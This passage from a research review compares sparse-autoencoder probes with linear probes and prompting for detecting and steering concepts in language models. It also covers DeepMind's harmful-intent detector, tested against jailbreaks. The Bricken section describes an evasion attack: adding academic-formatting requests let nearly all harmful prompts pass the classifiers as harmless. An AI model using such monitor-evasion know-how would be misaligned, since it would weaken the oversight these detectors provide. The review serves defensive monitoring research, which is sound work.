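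Each SAE probe was a logistic regression (the usual kind of linear probe) on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. In preliminary runs, probes with more latents did better, and so did probes on SAEs that leave more latents active for each token. Dictionary size hardly mattered. These findings fit poorly with the original argument, since the SAE probes improved as they became less sparse.

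The researchers compared them with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that correct one another's mistakes
- a small neural network

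Each got ten settings to choose from. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

To judge whether SAE probes were worth having, the researchers used their simulated practitioner, whose methods they call a quiver of arrows. If P is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes, the value of having SAE probes on a given task is

Δ = AUROC_test(best of P and S together) − AUROC_test(best of P)

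where "best" always means best on the validation data. A researcher who instead tried many SAE probes and reported the highest test score could make SAEs look better than they are, because some would score well by luck.

Giving a practitioner another method to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.92 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.90 on test data. A practitioner who chooses by validation score switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on test data. With 1,024 training examples, the researchers set aside 20% for validation, or about 200 examples, so small differences between methods were partly luck.

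Under these standard conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks the choice was the same with or without SAE probes, so Δ was zero. Switching to SAE probes therefore lowered the average test AUROC on the 14 tasks where they had looked best.

Some of the researchers' choices could have tilted the comparison. They used the layer where the baselines did best, which may have hurt the SAE probes, but they chose the SAE settings partly from test scores, which a practitioner could not do. They acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once creates more chances for a lucky validation score. When they compared the best SAE probe on each task directly with the best baseline, the SAE probes still did worse on average. The results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were similar, apart from a few datasets where SAE probes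 did well.

The researchers tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs tended to give slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and unfamiliar data

With plenty of clean data, a linear probe can easily distinguish the concept from the quirks, so latents are unlikely to help much. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as 2 examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. A developer could face any of these problems. For instance, real examples of a model deceiving its users may be rare, and people may disagree on which ones count.

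SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance, although the practitioner chose them on up to 40 datasets. With the smallest training sets, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. The quiver test does not work with mislabelled data because the validation labels are wrong too, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single 128-latent SAE probe. The SAE probe again did worse on average.

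The original hope was mainly that SAEs would help with unfamiliar data, which the researchers tested with eight datasets. Two were difficult versions of standard language tests. In three others, they changed the language of the text, and in the last three they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. They trained the probes on ordinary examples and tested them on 300 altered ones. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe.

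In one task, the probe had to tell whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". A latent that a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors" did this with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tested "living room" in 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. It had behaved much like a text search for two English words, and an actual text search could have done the original task with far less computation. All five baselines used activations, so the study does not show how many of the 113 tasks a word count could have solved.

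Bricken and colleagues had found the largest advantage for latents on translated prompts, the kind of change that made this latent fail. The two experiments differ in subject, model and dictionary, and a particular phrase may be more closely tied to one language than the idea of a harmful request is. An SAE probe that works in English may not work in French, so the researcher has to test it there.

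Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether such probes could be fixed by removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant. For each of three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Dropping the low-ranked latents raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. These gains were small compared with what the probes had lost on the altered data. The descriptions were also a poor guide to performance in at least one case. For the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for scientific equipment last, yet that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences (0.65).

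### Using the whole prompt

Most of these probes used only the last token, whereas Bricken and colleagues had pooled latents over the whole prompt. To see whether this explained the different results, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the standard comparison with max-pooled latents on a random sample of their datasets. The SAE probe won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

This apparent advantage for latents came from a comparison with a baseline that still used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had also tried max-pooling the raw activations, which means taking the highest value of each entry separately across tokens, but this works poorly. For example, suppose a concept is present when the first number in an activation exceeds the second. A token with the activation (2, 0) shows the concept, and a token with (5, 5) does not. Max-pooling the two gives (5, 5), which no longer shows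 the concept. Latents have less of this problem because a single latent is supposed to represent a whole concept by itself.

A fairer baseline learns which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe, whose score for a prompt is

s = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_u exp(q·h_u)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and the sums run over all the tokens in the prompt. The vector v plays the same role as the weights of a linear probe. The vector q, also learned, determines the weight a_t of each token. If q·h_t is much larger for one token than for the rest, the score is close to that of a linear probe applied to that token alone.

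The researchers then used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions of each kind of probe. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which was still about four times their share without pooling. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from pooling had therefore depended on a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check whether such pooling would have removed the advantage on the bioweapons prompts, because they did not have that dataset.

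### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Kantamneni and colleagues had tested many concepts, but most were of no interest to a safety team. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an experiment on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, which a safety team would care about. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task.

The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing models' refusals, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution set used other sources, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The researchers made both sets harder by adding jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model past its refusals) to some harmful requests and by putting other harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words. The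 label depended only on what the user wanted, so a request still counted as harmful when the jailbreak worked.

The tricks in the out-of-distribution set were different from those in training:

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four, including role-play and a computer-generated string of characters | Two others |
| Harmless tasks containing harmful-looking text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
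| Number of examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A probe that had merely learned to recognise the training jailbreaks would therefore have failed the test.

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Its success surprised the researchers, who think developers could already use linear probes to monitor their most advanced models with little compute.

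The SAE probes did worse. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and those with about 20 fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But on the out-of-distribution set, the SAE probes were distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The published SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than chats with the model, so the team also trained them further on chats, which closed only about half of the gap.

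Part of the trouble was that the SAE loses information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. For the original SAE, this lowered AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. On that set, the probe misranked about one harmful-harmless pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the linear probe on the original activations. The SAE had apparently discarded something that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts. In a related result, Bricken and colleagues had found that their classifiers did about as well with only the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct as they did with the latents.

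No detector can noticeably improve on 0.999, so the test could not have shown that SAEs were better. It could still show that they were worse, and by how much, but a harder task might have given a different ranking.

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations for why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe could not express it even with a perfect SAE. It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned its parts only in a muddled form. Some of the parts may be missing from the dictionary. Or the latents may represent misleading patterns just as well as real ones, so restricting a probe to a few latents does not protect against quirks in the data.

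If the latents are muddled or missing, better training could fix them. If harmful intent does not break down into a few latents at all, the method itself may be at fault, because harmful intent is exactly what a developer would want to detect. The concept may also be vague and depend on the values of whoever labels the data, but then it is surprising that the linear probe worked so well on new sources. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are partly right.

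The team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for now and turned to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues say that the probing result alone would not have persuaded them. They were also influenced by other teams' negative results in Kantamneni and colleagues' work, the steering benchmark AxBench, and a study that used SAEs to remove knowledge from models. They add that Apollo Research's later work on deception probes fits the same pattern. They doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability and suspect that the field has invested too much in them, though they do not consider them useless.

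The DeepMind study is not fully independent of the 113-dataset study. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, which used Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer of closely related models. On the other hand, the DeepMind team had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to succeed.

### Finding faults in the data

SAEs did help the DeepMind team find flaws in its data. While looking for the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, the researchers noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by treating every question as harmless. The researchers also found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before training the final probes.

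The linear probe's better result is harder to interpret because the researchers had cleaned its training data with the help of an SAE. Without the cleaning, they say, the probe would presumably have learned the same false cues and done worse on new data, but they did not measure how much worse. The quiver test does not measure this benefit either, because it evaluates an SAE only as a classifier, not as a tool for preparing another classifier's data.

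Bricken and colleagues found that their SAE-based classifier relied on a false cue. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. In the synthetic data, such requests came mostly with harmless prompts. The researchers made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting request to each version, and almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless. The attack also fooled the classifier trained on raw activations, so the researchers had used an SAE to find a weakness in the simpler detector.

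For comparison, they searched for a similar attack without the SAE by examining which texts activated the entries with the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier. They found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled neither classifier very often. But this was a weak baseline, because single entries of an activation seldom mean much. A better one is to run the whole raw-activation classifier over a large collection of text and read the highest-scoring passages.

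Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE latent that was active mainly on punctuation separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran their linear probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text. Its highest scores were also mostly on punctuation, so they could have found the flaw without the SAE.

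Something similar happened with CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent was active on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labelled as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, possibly because a classifier that uses only one number has less opportunity to fit the dataset's mistakes. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

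In both cases the researchers found the flaw with latents first and only later reproduced the discovery with a linear probe. By then they knew what to look for, so this shows that a probe can reveal such flaws but not that researchers would have noticed them. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the missing question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. Kantamneni and colleagues also see some advantages in SAEs, since descriptions of many latents are already available online and an SAE can separate several cues that a linear probe merges into a single score. Because the flaw is in the data, the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model that the developer wants to monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest using a small model's SAE to check the training data for a probe on a larger model.

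### Why the studies disagree

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about SAE probes. They tested the probes on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, using three Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope SAEs. They summed each latent's activity over the prompt, then set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then used these binary values from all 16,000 or more latents in the dictionary.

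They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive examples that the detector flags). SAE probes scored above 0.8 and often beat both baselines, which were a word-count classifier and a linear probe on the activations. Beating the word-count classifier suggests that the latents contained more than vocabulary. Beating the linear probe is less informative, because that probe used only the last token while the SAE probe used the whole prompt.

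| Study | Input to the SAE probe | Baseline | Result for the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Highest value of each latent in the prompt | Raw activations, last token or highest values | Slightly better on synthetic prompts, worse on the "human" set |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | 16 or 128 latents at the last token | Five classifiers on the last token | No average improvement |
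| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooled test | Highest values of 128 latents | Last-token and attention-pooled probes | Won on 8.7% of datasets |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 latents | Linear probe | Worse, especially out of distribution |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All latents, summed and reduced to 0 or 1 | Last-token probe and word counts | Often better |

Kantamneni and colleagues point out the weak baseline in their reply to Gallifant and colleagues. They also found that reducing latents to 0 or 1 made their own pooled SAE probes worse. But they took the highest value of each latent and used 128 latents, whereas Gallifant and colleagues summed the values and used the whole dictionary. The result therefore doesn't rule out that Gallifant and colleagues' method works better.

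In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both studies examined pooling over the prompt, so they warn against explaining the different results by saying that only one study pooled. They accept that the choice of baseline mattered, because the SAE probes' advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues changed the baseline within a single study. But the two studies also differ in their data, selection of latents and classifiers, and no published comparison isolates the effect of each. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that varies pooling, latent selection and classifier flexibility while keeping the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort the same.

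Such an experiment would still not show whether the results hold for other SAEs if it used the same ones. Apart from the work at Anthropic and the check on Llama, all of these results come from Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope. The dispute may therefore be partly about Gemma Scope rather than SAEs in general.

The favourable results do not show that SAE probes beat a linear probe with equal access to the prompt. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe. A safety commitment that names a property in advance, such as harmful intent, has a known target. They find an SAE more attractive for open-ended exploration, when researchers can use the same latents for many different questions, or when somebody has shown that it is more specific or needs fewer resources.

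## 2025 and 2026: AxBench and the dispute over its baselines

The probing studies of 2024 and 2025 tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only as detectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford benchmark that had also influenced Google DeepMind's retreat from SAE research, tested more than a dozen methods on both concept detection (telling whether a text expresses a given concept) and steering (making a model express the concept in its answers). Simple baselines beat the SAEs on both tasks, but a different baseline won each time.

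### Concepts, examples and hard negatives

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents, most of them written by OpenAI models. They sampled 500 descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE latents at each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore described an existing latent, which gave SAEs an advantage they would not have with a property chosen by a safety team. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the concepts as often very fine-grained and not organised by subject.

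Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and including the concept in its answers. Gemma wrote the negative examples by answering instructions as it normally would.

The test set also contained hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. GPT-4o mini chose the words and wrote the texts. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be a text about a savings bank. A detector that had only learned the word "bank" would wrongly flag it.

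### Detection

AxBench tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two ways. One used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. The other used the labelled training examples to find the latent in the dictionary that best separated positive from negative texts. AxBench also introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. For the prompted classifier, GPT-4o mini was asked to rate the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2.

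These are the average AUROCs for the main methods:

| Detector | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| Prompted classifier | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.924 | 0.911 |
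| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.755 |

The differences among the top three were not statistically significant. In a further test, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and the ranking stayed much the same.

The word-count baseline scored only 0.028 below the best average. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models. One such bias may be the style of GPT-4o mini, which wrote the positive examples, while Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. A detector could gain from recognising that style, though this would not help with the hard negatives, which GPT-4o mini also wrote. The prompted classifier may have scored slightly lower than it otherwise would have because it could give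 only three different scores, which probably produced many ties.

### Steering

To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction w to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αw

For difference-in-means and the linear probe, w is the same direction the detector uses. The strength α has no effect if it is too small and ruins the text if it is too large. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, picked the best one using five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

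GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), which is zero if any of the three is zero. In one example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking, which earned 1.5. In another, a model steered towards China answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero overall despite full marks for the concept.

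For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept, and the researcher puts it before the instruction without editing the activations directly. The fine-tuning baselines train the model, or a small addition to it, on the positive examples. One of them, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains small extra matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, and another, LoReFT, learns small edits to the activations.

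| Steering method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
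| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Prompting won clearly on the larger model and was about level with LoReFT on the smaller one.

### Two findings that people often conflate

AxBench found that prompting is best at steering and that methods such as difference-in-means are best at detection. People often conflate these two results. For example, *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, describes AxBench as a test of both steering and detection, then reports that prompting generally outperformed the other approaches, which is true only of steering. In detection, linear probes slightly outperformed prompted classifiers, so citing AxBench as evidence of the opposite gets its result wrong. This comparison does not settle whether prompted classifiers make good monitors of real models.

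A method's score on one task is also a poor predictor of its score on the other. The linear probe was second at detection and close to last at steering. Using labels to choose the SAE latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish the texts that activate a latent from the words the latent makes the model write. To find those words, they compare the latent's direction with the model's vocabulary and take the 20 best-matching tokens. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are among those 20. Its output score measures how much more likely the best of the 20 becomes when they amplify the latent after the neutral words "In my experience,".

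Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and could make the model write fluently about hair, but its input score was zero, meaning that none of the tokens that activated it most were words for hair. It may therefore be a poor detector of hair. Successful steering is thus weak evidence that a latent would work in a monitor.

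### Replies on behalf of SAEs

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had steered with badly chosen latents. When they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering score on Gemma-2-9B rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. These scores were far above AxBench's for SAEs, but at most about half of prompting's. The filter needs no labelled examples, so it preserves the main advantage of SAEs.

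The filter accounts for only part of the increase. Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387 without it, probably because their steering procedure differed from AxBench's. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose new labels for the latents as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with its topics, such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a crude detector that predicts a tag if the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. To measure how well a latent matched a tag, they used a modified F1 score:

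F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN), with k = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the share of posts that have the tag. The researchers set π₀ to 0.001, which scores each latent as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. If 1% of the posts have it, k is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. After excluding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

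They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents and scored the answers as in AxBench. For several forums, the latents did about as well as the LoRA reference in the AxBench paper, and therefore much better than that paper's figures for difference-in-means. The latents still scored lower than prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen call the work a partial rebuttal. The rebuttal covers only steering, because although they also use latents to predict tags, they do not compare the latents with a linear probe on that task.

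One of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanations for the improvement conflicts with the AxBench paper. They chose the steering strength separately for each latent and say that Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all of them, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it independently for every concept. The improvement probably came from the choice of latents and labels, because when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen latents under their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were close to AxBench's. The latents they had selected did better than random ones even under the Neuronpedia descriptions.

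The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that their latents had nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, and that easier labels would not fully explain this. They also used layers 17 and 32, which differ from AxBench's, and they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well when they tried the method with another set of SAEs.

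The LoRA reference may be too low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with the roughly 0.64 that Wu and colleagues reported. The higher score comes from the best of four learning rates. The paper gives no corrected figure for Gemma-2-9B, but if LoRA was similarly undertuned there, the relabelled latents are further behind fine-tuning than they appear.

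Prompting has also lost its lead on parts of AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes an activation-editing method that imitates the effect of a prompt, and reports higher scores than prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A ranking against baselines can change within about a year as people put more work into each method.

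Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. They describe SAE steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research. The objection to prompting is reasonable when the goal is to learn about SAEs, but someone who only wants to control the output has no reason to ignore the best available method.

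The way they selected latents also limits the result. They searched a dictionary for the tags it represents best, whereas a safety team starts with a property and needs a latent for it. A dictionary could have excellent latents for 50 Stack Exchange topics and none for deception.

### Choosing the output language

In *CLaS-Bench*, difference-in-means beat both prompting and SAEs at steering a model to answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their relevance to the question.

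Difference-in-means on raw activations averaged 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents averaged 42.3. A prompt such as "Respond in German" scored 67.7 when written in English and 67.3 when written in the target language. Prompting scored lowest, at 7.1, when the target was English, because the model tended to answer in the language of the question instead. But for six languages, including Tibetan, Maltese and Swahili, at least one of the prompts beat difference-in-means.

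The linear probes were again better at detection than at steering. They identified the language of a text with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but averaged only 48.6 when used as steering directions, with 95.7 for English and 9.0 for Greek. However, the probes had less data than difference-in-means, which used 10 million tokens per language.

Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the 42.2-point gap between raw activations and latents does not show that the SAE is the cause. The setting selected for raw activations used layer 20, the one for latents used layer 25, and SAEs were available at only five layers. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the gap may come from information lost in the SAE's reconstruction or from poor coverage of some languages in its training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues doubt the first explanation because the experiment added the reconstruction error back after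 each edit. The result therefore shows only that one complete procedure outperformed another on this task.

The researchers computed the steering direction from the latents' average activity on texts whose language they knew. They did not use descriptions of the latents, so wrong descriptions cannot explain this gap.

### Wrong labels on good latents

In AxBench's detection test, by contrast, most of the SAEs' shortfall came from how the latent was chosen. Choosing it with labels instead of by description closed about nine-tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. The dictionary evidently often contained a much better latent for the concept than the one whose description the concept came from. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this is at least part of why the SAEs did poorly.

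A low score may result from a wrong label on a good latent, but a developer who trusts that label would still get alarms on the wrong inputs.

Better descriptions of latents should help with steering, but the evidence so far is modest. *From Input to Output* (2026) picked latents for steering using descriptions of both what activates each latent and what it makes the model write. On AxBench's concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this improved the overall result by 23% over no selection. But the average score without selection was only 0.140, compared with 0.731 for prompting in the original study.

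Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples is a more effective fix, but it gives up the advantage of needing no labels, and the same examples can be used to train a simple detector. With the same 144 examples, SAE latents reached an average AUROC of 0.917 and difference-in-means detectors reached 0.942. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) made a similar comparison with a different kind of SAE, using the same 600 labelled texts to choose either one latent or one raw coordinate of the activations for each class. The raw coordinates did better in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.18 AUROC. *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also chooses its latents with labelled examples, so its results don't measure how well SAEs do without labels.

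In AxBench, the 144 labelled examples for a concept cost less than a cent, because GPT-4o mini could write about any topic on request. Labelled examples of real deception are much harder to obtain, so a latent that detected deception without them would be far more valuable, provided that its description was right. Checking the description would still require some known cases of deception.

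## 2025 and 2026: sparse autoencoders compared with random ones

SAEs usually reproduce a model's activations accurately, and a language model can usually describe what each latent responds to. A supporter of SAEs could cite high scores on these two measures in response to the poor results in detection and steering, arguing that an SAE is meant to break activations down into the concepts a model has learned, not to act as a classifier. In 2025 and 2026, two teams tested SAEs with the kind of random control that others had used on saliency maps in 2018. One team replaced the language model's weights with random numbers, the other fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and many of the scores hardly fell.

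### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
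- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice

Heap and colleagues measured interpretability automatically. Llama 3.1 70B writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. Then, given other texts with some words marked, it uses only the description to predict whether the marked words activate the latent. The score is an AUROC, averaged over 100 latents per SAE.

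In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where latents from random versions scored relatively low. Measures of how accurately the SAE reproduced the activations did not clearly separate trained from random models. Another common measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It could not be compared between trained and random models, because a random model predicts text badly either way.

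Interpretability scores also stayed similar when the SAEs reproduced the activations much less accurately. Heap and colleagues found this with some very small SAEs, which had only twice as many latents as the activation had entries and four latents active at a time.

A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did separate the models. If p_t is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most, the entropy is

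H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. It stayed low in the random models. High entropy alone is weak evidence of abstraction, because the control had the highest entropy and its latents made no sense. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

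A random model can produce describable latents because text is already sparse. Only one word in the vocabulary occurs at any given position. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are directions. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small artificial examples Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserved this sparse structure and perhaps strengthened it. They leave open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in language models.

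### The single-token explanation

The paper first appeared in January 2025 under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Researchers debated it in a LessWrong thread called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The thread's title alludes to a study that had cast doubt on much brain imaging. Several commenters accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring method. They argued that latents that respond to one token are the easiest to describe, and that random models have many of them. One commenter was willing to bet that latents from random models are much worse than those from real ones.

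The commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had run this control in 2023, in its first SAE paper. When the one-layer model had random weights, the SAE learned many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as LaTeX or code, and Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

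The entropy measurements and the examples in the paper's appendix both support the commenters. In the appendix, each of the nine latents from random versions of the largest model responds to a single token, such as "papers", "Fest" or "Christian". Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

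The descriptions can be poor even for such simple latents. One latent activated on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that this kind of scoring makes it hard to separate the description's quality from the latent's interpretability.

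### 3,200 known features

In a real model nobody knows the true list of concepts, so a researcher can't check an SAE's dictionary against it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from a list they had written themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions f_i in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

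x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i

where b_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, the correct settings, which nobody would know for a real model.

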